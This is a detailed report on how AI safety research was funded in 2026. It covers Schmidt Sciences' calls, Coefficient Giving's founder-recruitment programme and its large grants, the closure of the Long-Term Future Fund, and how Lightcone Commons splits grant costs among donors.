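Schmidt Sciences sought more ambitious projects in its 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call. Applicants could request up to $1 million, or between $1 million and $5 million or more, for one to three years. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger sum. It would hold these to a higher standard and give priority to projects that were clearly a main focus of the lead researcher's work. The $20 million that Manifund expects it to give in 2026 would pay for only four grants of $5 million.

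Under the call's research agenda, researchers could study why models learn goals that break down in new situations, develop tests and remedies that keep working in such situations, or find ways to supervise AI systems that are better than people at a task. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* justified these topics by comparing the building of advanced AI to alchemy, in that developers add data and computing power and hope for good behaviour, with little ability to predict what a model will do under new conditions. It gave a more specific reason for the work on supervision, which was that most earlier work had been theoretical but models had become capable enough for researchers to test the theories. Berger gave a very similar reason for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

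Like the government funders, Schmidt Sciences publishes criteria, sets a deadline and uses outside reviewers, but it keeps more discretion. Its staff and reviewers assess proposals "holistically", so a brilliant idea can make up for a weakness that would have ruled it out at the Alignment Project. It accepts proposals that match none of its listed questions if they serve the same scientific purpose. It was also considering grouping separate winners to speed up progress on supervising superhuman systems, which would be a step towards active grantmaking. Like Open Philanthropy, it pays indirect costs only up to 10 per cent.

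The call was unusually direct in its warnings to applicants. They would not be competitive if they proposed a new benchmark without showing that it measured what they said it did, or if they wrote "we will explore" instead of describing an experiment. Open Philanthropy had needed a long guide to make the same point in 2025. Such a warning takes a funder almost no effort and may save its reviewers from reading many weak proposals.

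Schmidt Sciences also ran a smaller pilot call on interpretability in 2026, offering $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years. Tel Aviv University, which circulated the call to its staff, lists three directions: detecting deception by language models, steering models towards truthfulness, and applying either method. The researcher who wanted to use probes to catch a misbehaving agent would have fitted this call better than any of the 21 areas on Open Philanthropy's list, if she could frame the misbehaviour as deception.

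Outside AI safety, Schmidt Sciences funds individuals. In September 2026 it promised up to $20 million to eight researchers it calls Polymaths, up to $2.5 million each, and in October it named 28 fellows in AI2050, a programme on the broader challenges of AI. So its preference for calls seems specific to AI safety. It had told applicants to the Trustworthy AI call that they would hear back in the summer. By 28 October its news list included the fellows and the Polymaths, but no awards from the call.

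## 2026: Coefficient Giving shifts staff from calls to recruiting founders

While governments and Schmidt Sciences were inviting bids, Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time persuading people to start new organisations. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director who leads its AI governance work, explained the change in a May 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026).

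Muehlhauser described a mix of three kinds of grant. Coefficient's AI teams fund proposals that applicants send in, often after an investigator has suggested changes. They renew grants and try to expand the best-performing grantees ambitiously. They also help create new organisations by working out what the field lacks and finding someone to build it. He wrote that the teams had shifted towards new organisations because they expected powerful AI sooner than before and still hadn't received good applications for many critical gaps. He didn't say what share of the money or staff time went to each kind.

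### Why the governance call closed

An applicant has already chosen a problem, designed a project and usually found the people to do it. With a renewal, Coefficient also knows how the organisation has performed. One of its grantmakers commented under Muehlhauser's post that staff make some renewals very quickly. To create an organisation, staff have to do much of the applicant's work themselves, and they may never find a suitable founder.

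The first grants to new organisations are also fairly small. Coefficient's starting grants for founders now range from $200,000 to $2 million, while its latest renewal for the research group Epoch AI was $68 million. If both took the same number of hours, staff would move at least 34 times as much money per hour on the renewal. A team that wants to create organisations therefore needs more people or has to drop other work.

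Muehlhauser wrote that the shift had forced his team to close a call for proposals. He didn't name the call in that sentence, but it was the one on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving gave the same reason in its closing notice, saying it wanted more staff time for "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". It had hoped to keep the form open indefinitely, but had warned that it might pause the call if it lacked the staff to evaluate applications.

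The call had covered six subjects, including technical tools for governance, AI companies' own policies, international agreements and law. It accepted requests for general support but discouraged proposals for new organisations with several aims, on the grounds that a new group should start with a narrow mission. This made it a poor way to find founders for ambitious new institutions, and improving the form would probably not have fixed that.

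Newcomers with ordinary projects lost the most, since former grantees still had a contact on the staff. For example, until January a law professor seeking $300,000 for a two-year study of who is liable when an AI system causes harm could send Coefficient an expression of interest, which it aimed to answer within three weeks. After January, she had no obvious place to apply there unless she wanted to build something larger. Coefficient said it was pleased with the applications it had funded and would probably run more governance calls, but hadn't decided when.

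### How staff create a new organisation

In late 2025 Muehlhauser had advertised for a recruiter to help his team with active grantmaking. He described the last step as persuading the chosen founder to take the money and build a version of the project that fits the founder's strengths and views.

The gaps he listed in that advertisement included advocacy on AI policy in countries that other groups had neglected, better specifications of how AI models should behave, and tools for detecting dangerous behaviour by AI systems in everyday use. He also wanted ways for rival companies or countries to calm a crisis, better reporting of AI incidents, and technology for checking that countries were keeping to a treaty. In May he added a credible scorecard of AI companies, better monitoring of the reasoning that models write out, and more independent auditors.

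One security project on the 2025 list was software to detect and block attempts to smuggle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of a company's network. Before starting such a project, a grantmaker would find out how serious the threat was, whether anyone was already working on it and whether a small outside group could do anything useful. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement for fellows on the technical team, staff write short assessments of these questions and interview outside experts.

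The grantmaker would then need to find an engineer who understood both network security and AI companies. Someone like that probably has a well-paid job and isn't reading calls for proposals, so persuading them can take longer than evaluating an application. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a career guide, mentions a grantmaker who travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job to help run an AI safety organisation.

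Speed also matters. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers leaving a major AI lab who used Coefficient's seed money to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought the grant probably would not have happened if Coefficient had been slower. Grantmakers may also help a founder find board members, employees or advisers.

The same approach can work inside an existing organisation. Julian Hazell, then a Coefficient grantmaker, thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy could run a good fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had considered the idea before, and his advice and a grant led it to go ahead. This took fewer resources than founding a new organisation would have, because the institute already had managers, a legal structure and a reputation.

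Berger makes an economic argument for this difficult work. Coefficient has usually tried to put each extra dollar where it will do the most good, which suits a funder ranking proposals. But he wrote that many of its best grants were far better than the last grant it could afford, and existed only because someone at Coefficient had recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organisation. A funder that only ranks the proposals it receives will never see such opportunities. He also pointed to other philanthropists who had done this, such as Ed Scott, who helped start the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington.

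Berger's argument depends on how often the attempts succeed. Muehlhauser reported strong success, much of it from finding people outside the staff's immediate networks, but he gave neither names nor a failure rate. Aaron Scher, commenting on his post, said he would want much more evidence before taking a job at Coefficient. He thought that building up a field is usually very hard and that Coefficient might do better to put more money into ordinary training and outreach. He described the current situation as plenty of money and few strong applicants. Hiring more grantmakers isn't obviously the right response unless they can turn their time into strong applicants.

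Some of the evidence may be private, since grantmakers often know things about grantees that they can't publish. But Coefficient could publish useful counts without naming anyone: how many projects its staff tried to start over the past five years, how many found a founder, and how many were still running two years later.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving added a public programme, *Project Tailwind*, to its private searches. It combined a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives with talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, more direct networking, pitch days and workshops. Coefficient didn't publish the size of the bounty.

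Applicants can ask for money at three stages, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes in the language of start-ups.

| Stage | Size of grant | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2M | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2M to $20M | 18 to 36 months | Launch an organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20M to $200M or more | No figure | Start with an exceptional team, or expand a proven organisation |

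Founders can apply for the next stage before finishing the current one, so someone whose idea is going well after three months can ask for seed money immediately. Individuals can receive a pre-seed grant without a legal entity. Coefficient will also consider public-benefit corporations (for-profit companies with a stated social purpose), although it finds nonprofits easier to fund. It encourages founders to budget for competitive salaries because it considers talent the main constraint.

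Candidates first submit a short expression of interest. Coefficient then invites promising candidates to send a proposal covering their record, abilities and plans, and may take especially strong candidates straight to a short pitch meeting. It aims to decide and pay soon afterwards.

Coefficient's *Build something important* lists ideas it would like to fund, each backed by a grantmaker who has studied the problem. Founders can also propose their own ideas. Coefficient strongly recommends talking to people already in the area before starting something new. Founders who find that an existing organisation is better placed to do the work can pitch a new team there instead.

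Tailwind is partly a call and partly an open application. Coefficient publishes a list of topics, but applicants don't have to choose one of them. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists Tailwind as a "Request for Proposals".

But the form is only one of several ways into Tailwind, and probably not the best. In *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, Coefficient Giving says it expects many of its most promising leads to come from scouts, referrals, networking and events. The form is there to help it find founders it would otherwise miss. Its systems automatically reject submissions that have no direct connection with catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-written, and it doesn't expect to answer all the others, though it had promised to answer everyone in the governance call. Tailwind is therefore mainly a search for founders that also accepts public submissions,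 and applicants who can get to a pitch day should go.

Scouts can approach the kind of technology entrepreneurs who mostly ignored the Future Fund's open call. But they could also recruit mostly people they already know, and Tailwind would then fund much the same circles as before. Coefficient could check whether this is happening by recording how each founder came to Tailwind and publishing the totals.

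Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published any results by early December 2026, such as a list of founders or the number of submissions. That is not surprising after three months. Even the shortest pre-seed grant, if awarded in October, would run until July 2027.

Berger's warning about treating grantees almost like subcontractors matters more here than it did for the 2025 call. A founder recruited to fill a gap that staff have already defined may depend on Coefficient for the idea, the first money and part of the board, whereas a researcher who answers a call has a job and ideas of her own and can walk away. In the same letter, Berger praised staff who take full responsibility for a problem, but admitted that this attitude can conflict with the openness of a funder that backs whatever is good enough. He gave no rule for balancing the two and expected the right balance to vary between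 fields and people.

Tailwind has some protection against the trap, because Coefficient Giving says the best founders will bring their own conviction, and founders may pitch ideas that depart from the list. It will become clear whether they really have that freedom when one of them wants to drop the original plan and ask for the next, much larger grant.

### Where the billion dollars goes

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

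In March, Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would be creating organisations that could absorb large sums only in 2027 and 2028. The total rose anyway, and very large grants seem to be an important reason. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made on catastrophic risks date from 2026. The three largest AI grants it described in September total at least $298 million, about 30 per cent of what it expected to commit that year.

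| Recipient | Sum | Period | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | No figure | A new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, for rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70M | Two years | Expanding an existing lab that works on controlling untrustworthy AI |
| Epoch AI | $68M | Three years | Tripling an existing group that tracks AI progress, and starting work on AI's economic effects |

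Two of these three grants went to organisations that already existed, though Coefficient's staff may be spending more of their time on founders. The third went to Resolution, which is new, but Coefficient hasn't said whether its staff recruited Irving or he came to them.

Large commitments also make spending seem to grow faster than it does, because each one counts in full in the year Coefficient makes it, although the recipient spends it over several years. Epoch will have about $23 million a year, which is still a large increase. Its new grant is more than double the total it received from Coefficient over the previous four years, which averaged under $8.5 million a year. Redwood's new money is nearly twice the $36 million grant it had been running on, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

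Coefficient didn't label any of the three grants as general support. The Redwood and Epoch grants seem close to it, because both pay for the growth of an organisation whose plans resemble its past work, which was the governance call's condition for general support. But a grantmaker can attach conditions even when it funds a whole organisation. 80,000 Hours lists options such as paying for only part of the work or promising more if the grantee reaches certain milestones. Without seeing the grant agreements, outsiders can't tell how freely Redwood could move its $70 million to a new subject. Resolution had no track record, so it would not have qualified for general support under the governance call's rules.

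### Faster approval

A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient also shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led this work in spring 2026, after Coefficient had changed how it approved grants for the 2025 technical call. Coefficient approved $10 million in 12 days for the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

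This is close to what Karnofsky recommended in 2016, when he argued that the best-informed person should decide. It also makes small mistakes more likely, because fewer people look at each grant. That seems acceptable when renewing a grant to an organisation that staff know well. The risk is greater for a new organisation whose founder nobody at Coefficient had met two weeks earlier, although the first grant can be small and a founder who does badly need not get a second.

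The simpler process also makes the argument for hiring harder to judge. If approvals and investigations took up much of the staff's time, Coefficient's own rules caused some of the shortage of staff time. By September it had relaxed those rules and still called staff time the main limit on its impact.

### Short timelines and an expected wave of money

Coefficient gave two reasons for moving so quickly. Many experts had come to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, within a few years. The leader of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had also shifted toward this view after seeing rapid progress in AI, the spread of AI coding agents and the growth of AI companies' revenue. Coefficient also set up a team under Claire Zabel to plan specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams plan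 for a range of dates.

If those dates are right, a new organisation has little time to become useful. That favours giving more money to Redwood, which can use it at once, over founding a lab that may need two years to hire its staff. Muehlhauser nevertheless gave short timelines as a reason to create organisations, because nobody was filling the gaps. Both conclusions can be correct, but his depends on founders building their organisations very quickly.

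The second reason was an expected increase in donations. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together account for $37 billion to $100 billion a year in charitable giving across all causes once both companies had gone public. Only a fraction of that would go to AI safety. But 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, so even a small fraction would be large by comparison.

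Anthropic has since listed its shares. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. They haven't said how much will go to AI safety.

Coefficient plans to build organisations that can use the money well when it comes. It argues that a dollar is worth more to an organisation now than in two years, because hiring takes time however large the budget. But if the money comes late or is less than expected, organisations that have tripled in size will still need someone to pay their staff. Redwood's grant runs for two years and Epoch's for three.

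Much of the money for AI safety also depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), the founder of Manifund's regranting programme asks what would happen if leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's main donors, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter on his draft asked an AI model for the chance of such a fall and got 10 per cent, but would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had slowed down. Even so, organisations that lost funding would still have staff to pay.

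### Are grantmakers really the bottleneck?

Muehlhauser wrote his May post to attract applicants. He estimated that a new grantmaker on Coefficient's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied on 17 May that he could name five organisations (Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell) that could each take another $10 million and do more good than harm with it by Coefficient's own standards. He asked why, in that case, the money was sitting in an account.

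Alexander compared Coefficient with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary recommenders investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to organisations like these. He reasoned that if this works, Coefficient could do the same without a long search for rare talent. If it works badly because grantmaking is much harder than it looks, he argued, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

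Muehlhauser answered the next day with four reasons why a good organisation might still need money:

- The organisation wants a wider range of funders, and money from anyone but Coefficient is harder to find.
- It could do some good with the extra money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and staff can't look into every grantee's new needs every few months.
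- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or expansion that staff have no time to investigate.

He also suggested that in some cases Coefficient might just have approved a large grant and Alexander hadn't heard about it.

Only the last two reasons in the list support the claim that Coefficient is short of grantmakers. If an organisation wants other donors, Coefficient hiring more people won't bring them in. The second reason, Coefficient's bar for grants, directly answers Alexander, who had claimed only that the money would do more good than harm. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient wants each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient would turn down a grant that did 500 times as much good, though by most people's standards it would be well worth making.

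Muehlhauser didn't say which reason applied to which organisation, so the exchange doesn't show how much of the gap is due to staff. Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all five, most of them within the past year. A commenter called Larks suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason lay behind each gap. This would help other donors too, since they could safely fund an organisation that was only waiting in a queue but would have reason to be careful about one that Coefficient had looked at closely and rejected. But a funder's private doubts can damage an organisation once they spread.

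Muehlhauser said that, as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders respond to applications, while most of his team's new staff would probably work on strategy and active grantmaking. He also had information that made him doubt a few of the fund's choices. This explains well why Coefficient can't simply borrow the fund's S-process, but it fits awkwardly with the advertisement, because if new staff mostly do the work that moves the least money per hour, many of the idle millions will stay idle for a while. Muehlhauser could reply that a new organisation may grow to use tens of millions, as some have.

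Marcus Abramovitch, the Manifund regrantor who runs the Falcon Fund, disputed the claim on different grounds. He extrapolated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and assumed there were about 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, particularly since many of the workers are at companies or in government and need no grants. The Coefficient grantmaker who replied thought that 1,400 was too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use, because part of the job is to bring in people who don't yet work in the field. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and wrote that if there was a great deal of money and too little worth funding, perhaps grantmakers should do some of the work themselves.

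A commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell, who had by then left Coefficient, answered in June that AI safety funders were already doing less rigorous investigations than a year before. Berger has also rejected passing large sums to other grantmakers as a way around the staff shortage. He thinks regranting is useful where there is a particular case for it, but that moving grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to a grantee's doesn't make them more efficient. Although that argument is fair for full-time professionals, it is less convincing for the part-time recommenders and volunteer regrantors whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund use, because many of them would never take a full-time job at Coefficient.

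Coefficient's hiring standard explains some of the shortage. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring rounds routinely end with fewer recruits than planned, because Coefficient won't hire people below its bar and managers have little time to train them. The deadline for the May round had been moved to the 24th for lack of applications. In late June a rejected applicant posted what they said was the rejection email, which mentioned over 1,500 applications. Many of those applicants were probably unsuitable, but this suggests that experienced managers and exceptional candidates were scarcer than people willing to apply.

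Peter Slattery, another commenter, suggested that new grantmakers start with very small grants and receive larger budgets if they choose well. The technical team has begun something similar by taking fellows from MATS as junior grantmakers. The fellows help investigate grants, pitch neglected projects to possible grantees and, according to MATS, may draft a section of a future call for proposals. A section usually requires a long review of the research and conversations with many outside experts, so even the calls that Coefficient hopes to run again will need staff it doesn't yet have.

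## 2026: The Long-Term Future Fund closes and two open routes replace it

In August 2026, while Coefficient Giving was trying to hire grantmakers, Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, announced that he and the other managers were stepping back and that the fund would close. Small applicants had relied on its open form for nine years. EA Funds, the fund's parent, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff. Oliver Habryka, one of the departing managers, had already launched Lightcone Commons, where many donors share one pool of applications and pay part-time experts to judge them.

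### Why the managers stepped back

Parikh wrote that few other funders made AI safety grants when the fund started in 2017. Since then, others had set up large programmes for technical research, policy, field-building and people changing careers, and the fund's managers regularly advised new funds entering the field. Total funding has grown, as Parikh describes, but small applicants have gained less than the totals suggest. Before closing its governance call, Coefficient preferred first grants of at least $200,000, and several of the biggest funders take no general applications.

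Parikh also disagreed with the common view that the field needs more grantmaking capacity before the expected wave of donations arrives. He didn't think a shortage of "evaluator hours" was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He was more interested in helping the field notice important but underrated considerations and act on them decisively. He doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep understanding this requires, which is why the fund had relied on managers with other jobs in the field.

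This conflicts less than it seems with Luke Muehlhauser's claim that AI safety is extremely short of grantmakers, because he wanted most of his new staff for strategy and for finding founders, which is close to noticing what others have missed. The sharper disagreement is about where to find good judgement, which Coefficient expects from full-time specialists and Parikh expected from practitioners who make grants on the side. Nobody has compared the results of the two groups.

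Parikh's departure fits Muehlhauser's diagnosis better than it fits Parikh's own argument. He and the other managers left partly because other work felt more valuable to them. If the people with the best judgement keep deciding that evaluating grants is a poor use of their time, the field is short of good grantmakers, even if plenty of people could read applications.

His last reason was legal. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that hosts EA Funds, could make most of the fund's grants comfortably. But many of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the charity, so he began limiting which grants he would consider. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable and called his objection a matter of preference. EA Funds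 and the charity say they are improving the process, which the new fund will need because it has the same host.

Parikh decided not to hand over the fund's name because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team using the name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned. For similar reasons, the managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, which they planned to grant mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest went to the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million.

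### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds argued in 2023 that part-time practitioners make better grantmakers, but for the new fund it hired a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and advertised for a full-time grantmaker to join him. Lundin had run AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked in venture capital. Parikh is an adviser. EA Funds was following the example of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it says has grown recently mainly because the fund's head went full-time and hired a strong team.

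Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new idea can apply to the new fund at any time. Grants will typically be below $150,000, and EA Funds expects few above $300,000. Most will go to technical AI safety, governance and supporting work such as training and forecasting. A small share may go to other questions raised by advanced AI, such as whether digital minds could have feelings. Projects on pandemics or nuclear weapons qualify only if they involve AI. This makes explicit a preference for AI work that donors and applicants had complained was hidden in the old fund.

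The fund's founders think that what the field lacks most is organisations. Many programmes train people for AI safety, but far fewer help someone start an organisation, and a would-be founder has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a secure job. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. EA Funds also wants to act before the expected donations arrive. It cites Nan Ransohoff, who estimated the size of those donations and argues that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately. It also points to Coefficient's decision to raise its 2026 funding for the charity evaluator GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to prepare opportunities for later donors.

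Coefficient holds a similar view about organisations, but its staff often start with a gap and look for a founder to fill it. EA Funds thinks this works well for ideas that someone at a funder already has. Open applications let people propose things that nobody thought to request, and EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to come from such proposals.

This claim is hard to dispute, since a funder can't ask for an idea it hasn't had, but it's less clear how often open applications bring in such ideas. Most of the applications that the Future Fund's staff liked in their open call came from people already in its fields or in the effective altruism community. The best example from the Long-Term Future Fund is probably Alexander Turner's research, which Habryka kept funding although he disagreed with most of its directions. The new fund could test its claim by recording, for each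 grant, whether its staff would have thought to solicit the project without the application.

The fund may still issue calls. EA Funds told donors that a fund can do better than an individual because it sees thousands of applications, which reveal gaps that a request for proposals can then fill. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call started from subjects its evaluators already knew. A call based on applications would miss different things, because it would depend on who had heard of the fund, but the staff would at least learn what people outside their circle wanted to do.

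The $1 million in seed money would pay for about 24 grants of the old fund's average size, or six of $150,000. Manifund estimated that the new fund would give $4 million in 2026, so most of that would have to come from new donors, who have no record to judge it by. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with breakdowns by cause and grant size, descriptions of typical grants and figures on response times. The first is due before the end of 2026 and does not seem to have appeared by early December.

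Response times will matter most to applicants. The old fund had promised answers within eight weeks and often missed that deadline. This time EA Funds declined to set a target until it could meet one, and warned that replies would be slower in the first few months.

### How Lightcone Commons splits a bill

Habryka, who had worked on the software behind the S-process, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to offer a version of it to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year (Habryka, 2026).

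An applicant answers four questions, about the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics, and can edit the answers after submitting them. The platform also imported live applications from Manifund, from Grantmaking.ai and, where the applicants agreed, from the Long-Term Future Fund. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied. Funders can read every application and nearly every evaluation before they commit money. They can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or pick projects themselves. Habryka suggests two or three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten for one who has to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 for one who chooses projects directly.

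Each evaluator submits a funding order, a list of which projects they would fund first and up to what amount. Funders can do the same for projects, evaluators, or both. When several people want to fund the same thing, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose Funder A has a budget of $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while Funder B has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. Both would fund the first $100,000, so A pays a quarter of it and B pays three-quarters. Only B would fund the next $50,000, so B pays all of that.

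| Part of the grant | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $125,000 |

A was ready to spend $100,000 and still has $75,000 of it, which goes to the next project on its list, so Habryka advises evaluators to list considerably more projects than the money they expect to direct would cover. If Funder C joins with another $1 million and the same limit as A, the three share the first $100,000 in the ratio 1 to 3 to 1. A and C pay $20,000 each and B pays $110,000.

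The rule is meant to stop donors from holding back in the hope that another will pay, but some temptation remains. If A left the project off its list, the project would still get its full $150,000, all from B, and A would have another $25,000 to spend elsewhere. The main protection is that a round ends only when every funder has approved the final grants, and whenever one funder changes their budget or list, the others may change theirs too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, agreed that people could game the system, but not without it being obvious. That is probably true among a few donors who know each other, but gaming would be harder to police among a hundred new ones.

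Funders pay 5 per cent on top of their grants, with 2 per cent going to the evaluators and 3 per cent to the platform. On the $150,000 grant, that is $3,000 and $4,500. Large donors pay less, and Lightcone waived both fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The platform fee covers due diligence and sending the money, which can go through a nonprofit or, for recipients that aren't charities, a separate company. This arrangement lets Lightcone handle many of the grants that had been awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the platform warns applicants in India and Russia that it probably can't pay them.

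No evaluator or funder can block a grant that someone else wants to make. The platform's staff can decline to handle a payment, but the donor may then send the money directly.

Applicants who need money quickly may get a direct grant. Funders give chosen people, called direct grantors, budgets from which they can make grants immediately, much like speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $40,000, the project receives another $30,000 and the other $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round awards it nothing, the project keeps the $10,000, and the grantor has that much less to give unless funders choose to refill the budget. Applicants can enter the round without a direct grant, whereas applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost always need a grant from a speculator.

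### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and published a provisional list of funders, with sums that add up to about $24 million.

| Funder | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5M, with $10M over the first year if the round went well |
| First anonymous donor | At least $3M |
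| Second anonymous donor | At least $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

Tallinn and Moskovitz account for over 60 per cent of the total, and both had been funding AI safety for years. The Long-Term Future Fund was spending the last of its money. The main sign of new donors is therefore the $5 million or more from two anonymous people, though they may have given elsewhere before.

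The platform is mostly meant for future donors, especially employees who become rich when AI companies go public. Mowshowitz, a writer and one of the evaluators, expects these people to be busy and to know little about grantmaking. He thinks that by default they will pick safe, easily explained projects, give their money to cautious institutions that all make the same mistakes, or give little away for years. Following an evaluator they trust would take them only a few hours.

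He also reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had much better opportunities than earlier rounds, and that he would have been glad for his choices to receive vastly more money. This supports Scott Alexander in his argument with Muehlhauser, since an evaluator with limited time found more good projects than he had money for. But the evaluator's standard may be lower than Coefficient's, and he can't show that the extra grants would have met Coefficient's bar.

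Applications closed on 23 August, and Habryka planned to announce recommendations by about 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons said on its website that the first round's grants were decided and pointed readers to a report on them. The round's total and list of grantees don't seem to have been reported anywhere else. At the start of November, Manifund estimated that the platform would give $45 million in 2026, nearly twice the top of the planned range. The second round isn't due to finish until January 2027, so either the first round grew a great deal or Manifund was counting money that donors had promised for later.

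Someone who applied on the last day of the first round could expect an answer in two months, but applying a day later would mean waiting five, about as long as the worst case under the Long-Term Future Fund's return to rounds in 2025. When a commenter objected, Habryka answered that direct grants would be much faster. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thought would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. He wrote that he would be surprised if Lightcone Commons didn't end up as the fastest funder of comparable size.

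Habryka didn't want special tracks for particular subjects, but he left funders free to add their own, and two small funds are examples. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* says that applicants to that fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round. "Epistemics" here means how well people form accurate beliefs. Max Harms runs a fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes for completed research, after $27,000 in July, and planned to make very small grants to new projects through the platform. A themed fund inside a shared pool wastes less of applicants' time than a separate call, because a proposal that doesn't fit the theme can still win money from another funder.

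### Hours, loyalties and one pool of applicants

Recommenders in the S-process were already seriously short of time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked its 2026 recommenders for about 30 hours each. More than 200 applications remained after the first filter, which left under nine minutes for each even if recommenders did nothing else. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, as he had in earlier rounds, and still felt "starved for time". He wrote that the process was clearly breaking down.

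Lightcone Commons asks evaluators for more time but lets them cover fewer applications. New evaluators should expect to spend at least 60 to 80 hours on the first round and 20 to 30 on each later one, but may ignore applications outside their expertise. Mowshowitz plans to skip projects outside his main interests by default. That should improve the evaluations he does write, but there may now be no evaluator who wants to read an unusual application closely. Habryka says the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at least in the past, assigned every application to at least one recommender.

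The platform's staff read every application and give it several ratings of one to five stars. They also add subject labels and a score from Pangram, software that estimates whether an AI wrote the text. A commenter asked whether staff would in effect judge projects by their own criteria before the evaluators saw them. The evaluators can ignore the stars, but someone with 80 hours and several hundred applications will probably start with the five-star ones. Lightspeed Grants, a similar round in 2023, received about 600 applications.

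The fee may also influence what evaluators read. On a $20 million round, they would share up to $400,000, or about $57,000 each if the seven people confirmed at launch split it equally. Paying experts is a sensible response to the old fund's difficulty in keeping them. But an evaluator earns $400 when a funder follows their advice on a $20,000 grant and $20,000 on a $1 million grant, although vetting a stranger with a small project may take just as long. Habryka says many of the most effective grants are small. Funders who agree could pay evaluators more for finding them.

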